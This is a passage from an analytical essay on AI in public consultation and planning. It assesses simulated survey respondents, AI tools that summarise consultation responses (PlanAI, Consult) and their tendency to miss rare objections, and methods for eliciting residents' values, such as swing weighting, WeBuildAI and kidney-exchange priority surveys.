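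The simulated residents could not raise every concern. They could ask for a park, but not for lower rent or for the redevelopment to stop. Before they gave any input, the researchers had also treated every plot without housing or major green space as vacant. Dahongmen was once the largest clothing wholesale centre in northern China and still mixes homes with shops and warehouses, so some of the plots treated as vacant are probably places where people work.

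Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they left out land ownership and development costs, and write that they do not want to replace real residents. They sensibly suggest that planners use the simulation to anticipate objections before a consultation begins. Their claim that the discussions have content "controlled by the citizen members" is much harder to accept, because all the citizens are simulated.

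### How well do simulated answers match real ones?

The satisfaction score would still be informative if the model's answers matched those of real people with the same profiles. Researchers have mostly tested this with opinion surveys, and with much newer models than the Tsinghua team had.

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave sixteen models a description of a population and asked what percentage of it would choose each answer to a question. They count a model as worth r respondents if it has the same average error as a random sample of r real people. This gives r = V/G, where V is the variance of one random person's answer and G is the model's mean squared error.

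On 961 questions from older surveys, the models were as informative as a random sample of 6 to 23 people. On 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, after the models' training ended, they were as informative as a sample of 7 to 49. If a population splits 60 to 40 on a question, a random sample of 23 people typically misses the true share by about ten percentage points, and a sample of 49 by about seven.

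Simulating more people doesn't solve this. Bang and colleagues found that a panel of sixteen simulated individuals did not consistently do better than asking the model directly for the percentages. In their review of the field, *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, Hou and Wang (2026) explain that repeated runs give a more precise estimate of what the model would answer but don't narrow the gap between the model and the population.

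Checking several models against one another doesn't help much either. All sixteen models combined provided as much information as 25 respondents, only slightly more than the best model alone. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time.

The errors are also uneven. Half of the best model's squared error came from the tenth of questions on which it did worst. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They wrote the report for Verasight, which has an interest in the result because it sells surveys of real people, but Bang and colleagues' results are consistent with theirs. A question about a reservoir in one valley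 has little national prominence, so models may make large errors on it too.

Elections are a more favourable case, because pollsters ask about them constantly. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts for fourteen races. Simulated surveys did somewhat worse than polling averages, missing the margin between the parties by 8.3 points compared with 6.4. Both figures are averages that give large errors extra weight.

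### Groups that the models get wrong

A planning authority usually needs to know what particular groups, such as herders or tenants, think, and models do worse at this. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), Wang and colleagues tested four models in studies with 3,200 people across sixteen demographic identities. The models misportrayed groups and made their members seem more alike than they are. The researchers expect newer models to have the same problem if developers train them in the same way.

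Results from 2026 support that expectation. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a report from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, concludes that simulated surveys estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents also exaggerate the differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal. A planner who consulted such a simulation might expect every farmer to oppose a new forest and never hear from the farmers who want one.

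Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that simulation was substantially less accurate for less common groups such as Black Republicans, although some people had hoped it would be most useful for groups that survey companies struggle to reach. They also found that giving a model the same facts about respondents in a different order could change the overall result by ten points or more. Bang and colleagues' best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents on Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and a third set of international questions, which cover many populations that write less of the text online.

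An accurate overall average can hide these errors. Suppose a valley has 100 herders, of whom 80 oppose a plan, and 100 townspeople, of whom 20 oppose it. A model that predicts 50 opponents in each group gets the total of 100 right but misses that most herders oppose the plan and most townspeople do not.

Models predict people's answers much better when they have interviews and survey data from those people. Hou and Wang describe a study by Park and colleagues of 1,052 American adults. With only demographic details, a model predicted 60.4 per cent of a person's survey answers correctly. With that person's interview and other survey data, it predicted 72.8 per cent. This was fairly close to the practical limit, since participants who answered the questions again matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. But to use this method, an authority would have to interview residents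 first, which is most of the work that simulation was meant to avoid.

A smaller amount of real data can also help. In Bang and colleagues' tests, the best model alone estimated a subgroup's answers as accurately as a sample of 27 of its members would. When they gave it the real result for the whole population, its estimate was as accurate as one from a sample of 163. They also found that combining twenty real respondents with a model's prediction gives an estimate about as accurate as 43 respondents would. A small council could benefit from this method. However, Bang and colleagues recommend keeping human samples for underrepresented groups and important questions, and a reservoir that displaces forty households involves both.

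These tests give respondents a fixed list of answers, so they reveal little about whether a model can think of a concern that isn't on the list. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* provides some discouraging evidence. For questions that allow several answers, it charts options that people selected but the model systematically ignored.

Simulation is still useful for preparing a consultation. A planner could ask a model for fifty possible objections to a reservoir, investigate the plausible ones and add questions about them to a survey. An invented objection does little harm at that stage because residents can dismiss it. Researchers at Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies, reached a similar view after trying to simulate the answers of 996 Americans. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds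 Prolific study* reports that they recommend simulation for exploratory research but not as a substitute for measurement.

Even a perfect prediction of people's decision would not amount to their consent. If a model had correctly predicted in 1976 that the Yavapai would vote against Orme Dam, officials would have known the result, but the Yavapai would not have voted. Only the people concerned have the right to withdraw an objection, accept compensation or release a government from its promise to them.

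### PlanAI and the eighteen-hour task

Summaries avoid this difficulty because they start with what real people wrote. In England, Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, which serves two councils, built PlanAI with the University of Liverpool. PlanAI is a language model trained on fifteen years of local consultation data. According to *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), a blog post from MHCLG, England's housing and local government ministry, the tool splits each submission into comments, matches them to policy areas such as affordable housing, and summarises the comments on each chapter, policy or site.

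In the first trial, PlanAI summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, a task that took 18.5 hours by hand. Five more planning authorities then tried it and saved around 90 per cent of the time, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). These figures cover only part of the job, and staff in some authorities also spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting the data and rerunning the tool until the output was usable.

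The pilots also revealed errors that matter to residents. In Greenwich, the tool matched some comments to the wrong policy, and overlapping policies made this worse. If a comment about flooding on one site ends up under general environmental policy, the officer responsible for the site may never see it. Some early reports also didn't show how many people had raised each issue, so a reader couldn't tell whether a complaint came from one street or the whole town. The teams had to adjust the tool to fix this.

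Greater Cambridge let people opt out of AI summaries in its latest local plan consultation. About 5 per cent did, and officers analysed their responses by hand. People could also see and correct a summary of their comments before submitting them. This is a good safeguard because the person who wrote a comment knows best what its summary has missed. But it doesn't prevent omissions later, when the AI tool combines the comment with hundreds of others.

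MHCLG describes the output as an impartial account of all responses, since the tool doesn't weigh one view against another. But grouping comments also involves judgment. A comment that a road would cut through a family grave could be filed under heritage, transport or objections to the site, and each heading would bring it to a different official's attention. MHCLG's accounts of the pilots report the time saved, but not how many concerns the summaries left out.

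### What the tests of Consult measured

Consult, a tool for national government, has more detailed test results. The Incubator for AI, a UK government team, built it to help with the roughly 600 public consultations the government runs each year, some of which attract more than 100,000 responses. Consult reads all the responses to a question and generates a long list of themes, which the software and the officials in charge shorten. A language model then assigns each response to one or more of the remaining themes.

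In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested Consult, a tool that assigns themes to consultation responses, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as injections. Officials checked every assignment and left the themes unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. The average F1 score, which falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one, was 0.76 out of 1. For example, a response scores 0.8 if Consult assigns themes A and B and the official assigns A, B and C. The officials' corrections had little effect on which themes were most common.

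Consult did much worse at identifying points outside the listed themes. Officials added the label "Other", which marks such points, to 14 per cent of responses. They used it 793 times in total, while Consult used it 47 times. When officials added "Other", they also removed the label "No reason given" about a third of the time. Those respondents may well have given a reason that Consult missed because it wasn't on the list.

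Officials sometimes used "Other" for general negative feeling, or because they had overlooked a listed theme, so not every "Other" was a lost concern. But they later noticed that Consult's original long list had included most of the missing themes. The tool had dropped them when it shortened the list. The officials who approved the final themes had also seen the long list, so they share responsibility for the omission.

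The next large test, reported in Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), produced better results. In it, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. This time, officials chose the themes from the long list. In the main phase, reviewers left 73 per cent of Consult's assignments unchanged, and the F1 score was 0.816. They marked only 4.5 per cent of responses as "None of the above". Consult's accuracy didn't differ between responses from people who reported a disability and those from people who didn't.

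The Incubator also reports that Consult agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other (an F1 score of 0.710). That comparison favours Consult because all the reviewers started from its answers. Suppose two reviewers each change a random quarter of Consult's assignments and never make the same change. Each agrees with Consult on 75 per cent of responses, but they agree with each other on only about 56 per cent. The result shows that people often disagree about themes, but not that Consult is better than a person who works without seeing its answers.

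The Incubator reasonably concludes that the list hadn't missed any common theme, but it may have missed rare ones. In the main phase, 4.5 per cent of responses, or about 3,200, raised something outside the list. The test of theme rankings also left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses to a question. This makes statistical sense, because a few extra mentions can move a rare theme several places, but it is also likely to exclude a small community's objection.

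The Incubator tested its own product in both cases, and in neither did it set out to measure how often a summary omits a rare objection. The Department for Transport developed a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute, and Computer Weekly quotes a warning in the department's report that a language model may do worse on responses in poor English or slang. The innovation charity Nesta asked members of the public about Consult, and they wanted more human checking on sensitive and local issues. The government plans to offer the tool across all departments in 2027, according to its *Consult* (2026) sign-up page, so an independent test of rare objections would be worth doing soon.

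### How a fluent summary hides an omission

A summary that leaves out a concern still reads as complete. Officials use them because they don't have time to read every comment, so they usually have nothing to compare the summary with.

Standard accuracy scores may not reveal that a tool has missed a rare concern. Imagine 1,000 responses with one theme each, ten of which report unmarked graves on a site. If a tool assigns those ten to "traffic" and gets the rest right, its average score is 0.99, but its results don't mention the graves. A vague summary can also leave them out without making an error. "Some residents raised heritage concerns" is true of the ten responses, but an official who reads it won't know to look for graves. An entry in the OECD's database of AI policies lists overly general output among the risks that one public body had to manage when it used AI to analyse submissions.

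Canada's government used four language models from different companies to find themes in 64,600 responses to a consultation on AI policy. The law professor Michael Geist criticised the resulting report in a post titled *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026). Using several models may not be a reliable safeguard, because Bang and colleagues found that models tend to make the same errors, although they tested survey predictions and not summaries.

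The most direct way for a planner to test for omissions is to add made-up objections and check whether they appear in the summary. An officer writes twenty comments, each with a different unusual objection, adds them to a copy of the real responses and runs the tool. If only fourteen of the objections appear in the summary, the tool is probably omitting a substantial share of the real ones too. Some of the made-up comments should be long, badly spelled or full of slang, because real objections often are.

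An officer who reads a random sample of comments can estimate how often the tool assigns them to the wrong theme, but will often miss rare concerns. If six people out of 3,000 mention the graves and the officer reads 300 comments, there is about a 53 per cent chance that none of the six is in the sample. To find rare concerns, the officer would do better to read everything labelled "Other" or "No reason given", along with the themes that the tool dropped from its long list, because most of the missing concerns in the Scottish test were there.

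Another check is to compare each comment with the summary. The officer or a second program looks for the sentence in the summary that covers the comment, and the officer reads every comment that has no match. Checking only whether each sentence in the summary has a source would catch inventions but not omissions. Authorities can also publish the summary with the anonymised comments and give people two weeks to report what is missing, since the people who wrote about the graves would quickly notice the omission.

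### Objections written with AI

Residents can use language models too, which makes the number of objections harder to interpret. Campaigns used to hand out a standard letter, and an officer who received 400 identical copies could record them as one argument with 400 supporters. Now one person can generate 400 differently worded letters that make the same argument, each from an invented resident. A developer can do the same with letters of support. A summary's count of how many people raised each issue, which participants in the PlanAI pilots rightly wanted, would then be wrong.

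Online surveys already have the problem of AI answering in place of people. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI accounts could in theory earn $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join. Fake respondents are also hard to filter out. Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three screening methods. One of them, matching respondents to voter records, made the results less accurate because it removed real people.

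An authority that rejected every letter that looked AI-written would probably make the same mistake. Someone who struggles with written English may use a language model to turn a few notes into a clear objection. The concern is still that person's own, and the summarising tool may handle the polished version better than the notes. The authority mainly needs to know whether a real person affected by the plan agrees with the letter, and confirming names and addresses is a better way to find out than guessing who chose the words. But this check could exclude people who can't prove where they live, such as tenants without formal leases or people in informal settlements.

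How much the author matters depends on the type of concern. If a letter describes a field that floods every winter, an officer can check the field and will find the same thing whether a farmer, a campaigner or a bot wrote the letter. One accurate report should count for as much as 400. But if a letter describes a family that has fished the river for five generations and would refuse any payment to leave, its importance depends on whether that family exists. Officers could therefore record arguments separately from the number of confirmed people who make them, and investigate factual claims regardless of how many people repeat them.

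### Compared with an officer and 3,000 comments

Summaries by overworked officers have many of the same faults. Greenwich received 3,000 comments from 600 respondents and had three months to process them and revise its plan. If each comment took three minutes, one officer would need 150 hours, or about four working weeks, to read them all once. The officer would probably read less carefully in the fourth week than in the first.

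Conventional analysis usually begins with officials reading only some of the responses to draw up a list of themes. They can easily miss the six comments about the graves, for the same reason that a random check can. Consult generates its themes from every response, which helps it catch rare concerns, as long as nobody deletes them afterwards. Officials in the Scottish test also felt that it reduced their bias. Human reading isn't a reliable standard either, since two people who reviewed the same responses on disability benefits chose identical themes only 65 per cent of the time.

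In these tests, however, people noticed far more often than Consult when a response didn't fit the list. An authority could sensibly use the tool to sort the common comments and give officers time to read the unusual ones in full. In the first PlanAI trial, the tool saved more than eighteen hours. If officers spent even a third of that time on comments that fitted no theme, they would probably find more rare concerns than by reading everything in a hurry. If the authority instead uses the time saved to cut staff or shorten the timetable, it will get a faster summary but may lose the people most likely to notice what is missing.

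Neither officers nor software can summarise views that nobody submitted. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of rural Indonesia in which planning meetings relied heavily on local elites and left out poor and disabled people. Analysing the minutes would not have recovered the views of those left out. PlanAI can at least map where comments came from, so officers can see which areas they have barely heard from. Greater Cambridge could use the hours PlanAI saves to visit those areas and ask residents for their views.

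## How can people's judgments be built into the recommendation?

Officers who visit residents bring back stories, complaints and wishes, but an optimiser needs criteria, weights and constraints. Elicitation, which means finding out what people value through questions, choices or discussion, connects the two. Decision analysts usually ask people what matters to them, turn the answers into criteria, and find out how much each should count. They then show people the resulting options. If nobody likes these options, the analysts return to the criteria. More recently, researchers have trained AI systems directly on people's choices and votes.

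### Asking what matters before showing any options

In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney advised people to begin a decision with their values and use these to invent better options. People usually begin by comparing the options in front of them, so they think only about the values that separate those options. Residents who are shown four plans for a valley will discuss those four. But if an authority first asks what they would hate to lose, somebody may mention the path to the family graves, and an engineer can then draw up a plan that keeps it.

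Asking people why something matters to them helps to separate ends from means. A resident may ask for a higher flood wall because her mother lives beside the river. The wall is a means to her mother's safety, which a warning system might also achieve, so an optimiser that treats the wall as an end will rule out good alternatives. A herder may value grazing the common as an end in itself, in which case an optimiser that treats grazing as a means will recommend a poor substitute.

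People also forget much of what they care about. In 2008, Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Keeney reported experiments in which people listed their objectives for an important decision of their own. They left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant, and considered the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. An authority should therefore ask residents about their concerns more than once, and show them concerns that people in similar places have raised.

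Each answer then needs a measure. Some concerns have a natural one, such as the number of households that must move. For others, analysts can write a scale in words. Access to the graves might score 10 if the path stays open, 5 if families have to take a long detour, and 0 if water covers the site. Some answers should become constraints. Others, such as a demand for a public hearing, don't belong in a comparison of plans.

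### Swing weighting

As the comparison of two dam sites showed, a weight means little unless people know what the ends of each scale stand for. In swing weighting, people therefore judge the actual differences between the plans. In the invented valley, for example, yearly income ranges from 2 to 9 million across the four plans, flood damage from 8 million down to 1 million, and the number of households that must move from 40 down to 0.

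The analyst asks a valley resident to imagine a plan with the worst figure on every criterion, then to choose the one criterion she would move, or "swing", from its worst figure to its best. She chooses to let all 40 households stay, and that swing gets 100 points. Relative to that, she gives 60 points to cutting flood damage by 7 million and 40 to raising income by 7 million. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A resident of the town downstream gives 100 points to flood damage, 60 to income and 40 to the households.

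The table rescales each criterion so that the worst plan scores 0 and the best scores 10, then calculates each resident's weighted sum.

| Plan | Income | Flood damage | Households | Valley resident's total | Town resident's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 0 | 7.1 | 10 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Farmland | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Reservoir | 7.1 | 10 | 0 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| Half forest, half farmland | 4.3 | 2.9 | 10 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

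The valley resident's weights put forest just ahead of farmland. If she had given income 50 points instead of 40, farmland would have ranked first, so the analyst shouldn't put much weight on forest's lead. The reservoir comes last with either number, so that conclusion is much safer.

The weights apply only to these ranges. Suppose engineers redesign the reservoir so that it displaces 4 households instead of 40. The swing from worst to best is much smaller, so the resident should probably give it fewer points. If the analyst keeps the old weights, each household will count ten times as much. If a resident says that no gain could justify moving a family, she may hold a protected value, and the analyst should consider a constraint instead of pressing her for a number.

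The public can also set weights by voting. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method for dividing a public budget in which citizens vote on the algorithm's settings before it runs. They decide how much of the money to allocate according to individual votes and how much weight to give each area of impact.

### When people reject the options

Residents can also choose from a Pareto front without giving any weights. In the valley, for instance, they can see that choosing the reservoir over the forest would bring in 5 million more a year, prevent 2 million of flood damage and force 40 households to move.

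Their reactions also help the analyst check the criteria. The forest plan scores best under the valley resident's weights, but she may reject it when she sees on a map that the trees would cover the common. The analyst can then add grazing as a criterion and search again, perhaps finding a plan with trees on the slopes and pasture on the valley floor. Revising the objective while the plan is still a draft applies the remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved can work.

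Methods that only collect and combine preferences leave out this step. *What If I Don’t Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) uses the assignment of students to schools to argue that combining individual preferences isn't enough for democratic control of an algorithm. A family can rank every school on a list but have no way to say that its neighbourhood needs a better one.

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

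Interviewing every resident about swings takes time, and the valley resident's answers cover only one decision. An organisation that makes thousands of similar decisions could instead train a model on each person's choices. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Staff picked the recipients by hand, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more fairly but feared that this would make volunteers drive further.

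The study took a year and had 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one in each pair should get a donation. Eight factors described each recipient, including travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation. From these choices, the software estimated how much weight each participant gave to each factor.

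Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Fifteen stayed long enough to compare their rules with the model the software had learned, and ten of them preferred the learned model. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models predicted an average of 83 per cent of their answers to 50 new questions, and the handwritten rules predicted 78 per cent. For one volunteer, the learned model was right only 56 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance.

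When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the eligible organisations. The software combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives the first of m organisations in each ranking m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on down to 0. Staff then choose from the twelve organisations with the most points.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the least got about 20 per cent of the donations, compared with 5 per cent under the staff's decisions. The food also went to poorer areas, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. On these records, the charity's fear that fairness would require more driving was wrong. But nobody drove the new routes, so the test can't show whether volunteers would have accepted them.

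The process also corrected the staff's belief that volunteers cared most about short drives. The volunteers' models varied widely, and some gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One employee suspected that the staff had mostly been hearing from people who complained.

The idea of letting models vote came from earlier work. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) applied it to public answers about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that AI components contributed by different groups could vote in the same way, although its own systems ran centrally.

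### Priorities for a kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, and several sets may tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public judgments to break the ties.

The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, which facts about a patient should and shouldn't affect priority for a kidney. The most popular categories were age, health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers turned these into three attributes with two possible values each: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This gives eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289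 people then went through every pair and chose who should get the kidney.

The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people choose patient i over patient j is

P(i over j) = pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the patients' scores. A young, healthy patient who rarely drank scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24. The model therefore predicts that people would choose the healthy patient 81 per cent of the time, since 1 ÷ 1.24 = 0.81. An old patient who drank heavily and had had cancer scored 0.003.

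In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 per cent of patients found a match with or without the priorities, but with them, patients of the most popular kind found one nearly twice as often as those of the least popular kind. Almost all of this difference was among patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. The effect came mainly from the order of the scores, since replacing them with nearly equal numbers in the same order barely changed the results.

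Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties, because the survey had asked people to choose between two patients, not whether one popular patient should get a kidney ahead of two unpopular ones. An authority should be equally careful with residents' answers. For example, a survey about minor changes to a river path is little evidence of whether residents would accept a dam that floods the path entirely.

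They called the study a proof of concept and advised against using its weights in a real exchange. A single set of weights also hides disagreement among participants. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), addresses this by estimating the range of participants' views and matching with a set of weights drawn at random from that range, so less common views influence some decisions.

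### A redistribution rule trained on votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, mostly from the AI company DeepMind, trained a system on votes about a policy's results. They used an investment game with four players. In each round, players decide how many of their coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players.

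Suppose one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and everyone puts in all their coins. The 16 coins grow to 25.6. An equal split gives each player 6.4, so the rich player would have done better to keep the 10 coins. Paying players in proportion to what they put in gives the rich player 16 and the others 3.2 each, which preserves the inequality. A third rule pays players according to the fraction of their own coins they put in. Since everyone put in the same fraction here, each player again gets 6.4, which discourages the rich player from contributing.

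The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted in earlier games. Another network tried different ways of dividing the fund and learned which ones won the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of real people then played under the learned rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

The learned rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against the equal split, 60.8 per cent against payment in proportion to coins, and 54.5 per cent against the third rule. In the most unequal games, it had no reliable advantage over the third rule. The researchers also paid 61 experienced players to divide the fund themselves, with a bonus for every vote they won. People preferred the learned rule to these human referees by 63.3 to 36.7 per cent. The learned rule favoured players who contributed a large share of their coins, but gave almost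 nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of theirs.

Koster and colleagues see their method as a way to design policies, and elected officials would still decide whether to adopt them. In a small game with real money, the method produced a rule that nobody had proposed and most players liked. But the game included every consequence that mattered to the vote, and players felt those consequences within half an hour. Residents voting on a reservoir would have to judge effects that might take decades to appear.

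The team then studied a shared resource in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024; journal version 2025). In this game, a system hands out resources from a common pool, and players can keep their share or return some of it with interest. If they return too little, the pool runs out. This time, the researchers trained the system to maximise the players' total return instead of their votes. It learned to give more when the pool was fuller, and to give less for a while to players who had kept too much. The team then wrote a simpler rule based on this behaviour, which worked about as well and was more popular with players. The change of objective matters because the researchers chose total return themselves, whereas voting had let players apply whatever standard they liked.

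### Who answers the questions

The people who ate the donated food in Pittsburgh had no model or vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely knew how the charity worked and that it had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. All but one of the participants were white. Participants agreed that different groups should have different amounts of influence, and on average they gave the charity's staff 46 per cent of the votes and the recipient organisations 24 per cent. Three of the charity's staff and eight people from recipient organisations took part, so each charity employee had about five times as many votes as each person from a recipient organisation.

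In the kidney study, members of the public judged patients, but the researchers didn't consult patients, donors or surgeons. Participants took seven minutes on average to complete the second survey, or about 15 seconds for each choice between two people. Freedman and colleagues wrote that a real kidney exchange should involve everyone with a stake in it and give those who set the priorities access to expert advice.

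The mix of respondents can determine the outcome even if everyone answers carefully. If the analyst in the valley averages the weights of one valley resident and one town resident, the forest beats the reservoir by 6.4 to 5.8. With three town residents for every valley resident, the reservoir wins by 6.5 to 6.0. An authority that surveys the region's residents at random would probably get a result closer to the second, because more people live in the town.

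*Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) discusses both the food and kidney studies and warns that learning from people's judgments may perpetuate injustice. It gives the example of a Seattle committee that decided who would receive dialysis in the 1960s. The committee relied heavily on judgments of social worth, which reflected its members' own values and favoured people of higher economic status. A model trained on the committee's decisions would have learned to favour the same people.

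### Answers that change with the question

Freedman and colleagues gave age as an example when they asked what should affect a patient's priority. Eighty of the 100 participants said that age should count, far more than named any other category. The researchers acknowledge that the example probably influenced participants, although age had also been a common answer in earlier informal surveys. Any authority that follows the advice to prompt people's memories faces the same problem. It can reduce the problem by asking an open question first and recording the concerns people raise before showing them any examples.

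How people's judgments are collected matters, as well as the wording. In Pittsburgh, one of the charity's managers thought about daily operations when choosing between pairs of recipients, and the model learned from her choices emphasised travel time. When she wrote her own rules, she favoured poor areas. Other participants said that choosing between pairs felt emotional because it reminded them of real organisations, while writing rules felt "robotic".

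The manager kept the learned model because it reflected what mattered in practice. But the charity wanted an algorithm partly to change its practice, and her written rules may have described that aim better. One man from a recipient organisation kept his written rules instead, because he thought policy should follow principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case choices. He did so even though the rules predicted only 76 per cent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 per cent.

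These disagreements are useful if the analyst shows them to the person. One volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't count. An analyst who had only his first set of choices would have treated that inconsistency as his considered view.

### Concerns that nobody could express

A model can learn people's views only on the criteria they are shown. In the kidney study, 18 people said that having dependants, such as small children, should raise a patient's priority, and 5 said it shouldn't count. The researchers kept only the three most popular categories, so people in the second survey couldn't favour a patient for having dependants. In Pittsburgh, the team kept the factors that people mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. Both choices kept the task manageable, but such choices tend to exclude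 concerns that are rare or hard to measure.

A well-designed system for housing homeless people can still miss a lot. For *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues interviewed thirteen policymakers in Los Angeles about a proposed model. The model uses past records to assign each person to a queue for basic services, short-term rental help or permanent housing with support, to maximise the number of people who leave homelessness. On past data, it would have helped about 300 more people leave homelessness.

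The policymakers listed many things missing from the model. The city's database may record only that two people each have a disability and a chronic illness, when one has a prosthetic leg and asthma and the other has schizophrenia and serious lung disease. A shared shelter can be traumatic for someone who has spent a long time in jail. Some people need a more structured temporary place before they can manage a home of their own. The model also treats all supported housing as equal, although some units are in worse areas, and it doesn't include people's own preferences, even though they can refuse whatever they are offered.

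A more detailed database would fix the problem with disabilities, but preferences depend on the particular home, so someone has to ask the person when that home becomes available. The policymakers also said that politicians sometimes intervene to get a particular person housed, an influence no designer would want a model to learn.

The policymakers also disagreed about what fairness required. The model could give racial groups equal rates of supported housing or equal rates of leaving homelessness, but probably not both. Some preferred equal access to housing because past discrimination could distort the predictions of who would do well. Another pointed out that not everyone needs supported housing.

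Das describes a similar choice between three principles for dividing scarce resources, based on the work of the political theorist Jon Elster. Suppose only one of three people can get help with housing. Their chances of being housed next year are 10, 40 and 80 per cent without help, and 30, 85 and 95 per cent with it. Helping the person in greatest need would mean choosing the first, helping the person who would gain most would mean choosing the second, and helping the person most likely to end up housed would mean choosing the third. Accurate predictions don't show which principle is right, so somebody has to choose one before the system can rank anyone.

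Another American county has used a machine-learned housing score for years. It predicts whether a person will make more than four emergency room visits, enter a psychiatric hospital or go to jail within a year, and people with higher predicted risks get higher priority. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) showed 21 people comic strips that explained the system's design step by step. Twelve were or had been homeless, and the others worked for the county or for charities.

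Some participants thought the score measured people's cost to public institutions better than the danger they faced. A county worker described someone who goes to the emergency room every week, then moves into a tent and stops going. The person's health has probably worsened, but they appear in the records to need less help. Others said that people who avoid hospitals because staff have mistreated them may be missing from the data. These are specific and useful criticisms of a proxy, although some county staff had doubted that people without technical knowledge could give such criticism.

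The county had previously used a questionnaire, and one charity worker recalled that people could discuss adding questions to it at least once a year. Participants said these discussions ended when the county adopted the algorithm. The county had good reasons to replace the questionnaire, whose faults included intrusive questions and unreliable answers. But the county could have kept the yearly discussion and used it to review what the new score predicts.

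### Majorities and minorities

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that training a system to win votes could produce a "tyranny of the majority". In their game, the minority was the rich player, who had some protection because they could stop contributing. A version of the system they trained on simulated selfish players gave most of the money to the three poorer players. The rich player quickly stopped contributing, the fund shrank and everyone suffered, so this policy didn't win over the majority even in the most unequal games.

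The forty households in the valley have no such power, because the reservoir works just as well without their cooperation. A system trained on the whole region's votes would be unlikely to spare them unless the town's voters cared about them. Koster and colleagues suggest adding protection for minorities to the objective, much as laws protect them. A constraint would protect the households more firmly, as it did the sacred site.

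The way votes are counted also affects minorities. Suppose 60 people from the town and 40 from the valley rank three plans. The town's voters prefer the reservoir, then the forest, then the half-and-half plan. The valley's voters prefer the forest, then the half-and-half plan, then the reservoir. If only first choices count, the reservoir wins by 60 to 40. The Borda rule gives a plan two points for each first choice and one for each second choice, so the forest gets 140 points, the reservoir 120 and the half-and-half plan 40. The forest wins because the town's voters rank it second rather than last.

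But if officials remove the half-and-half plan, which is nobody's first choice, the reservoir wins under the Borda rule too, by 60 points to 40. Whoever draws up the list can change the winner by adding or removing a plan that has no chance of winning. Voters can also exploit the rule. If all the town's voters pretend to like the forest least, it falls to 80 points and the reservoir wins with 120.

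Lee and colleagues think this kind of tactical voting is unlikely in their system, because each person's model is used in many unpredictable decisions. That argument is reasonable for food donations, but it doesn't apply to a single vote on a dam, where everyone knows what is at stake.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

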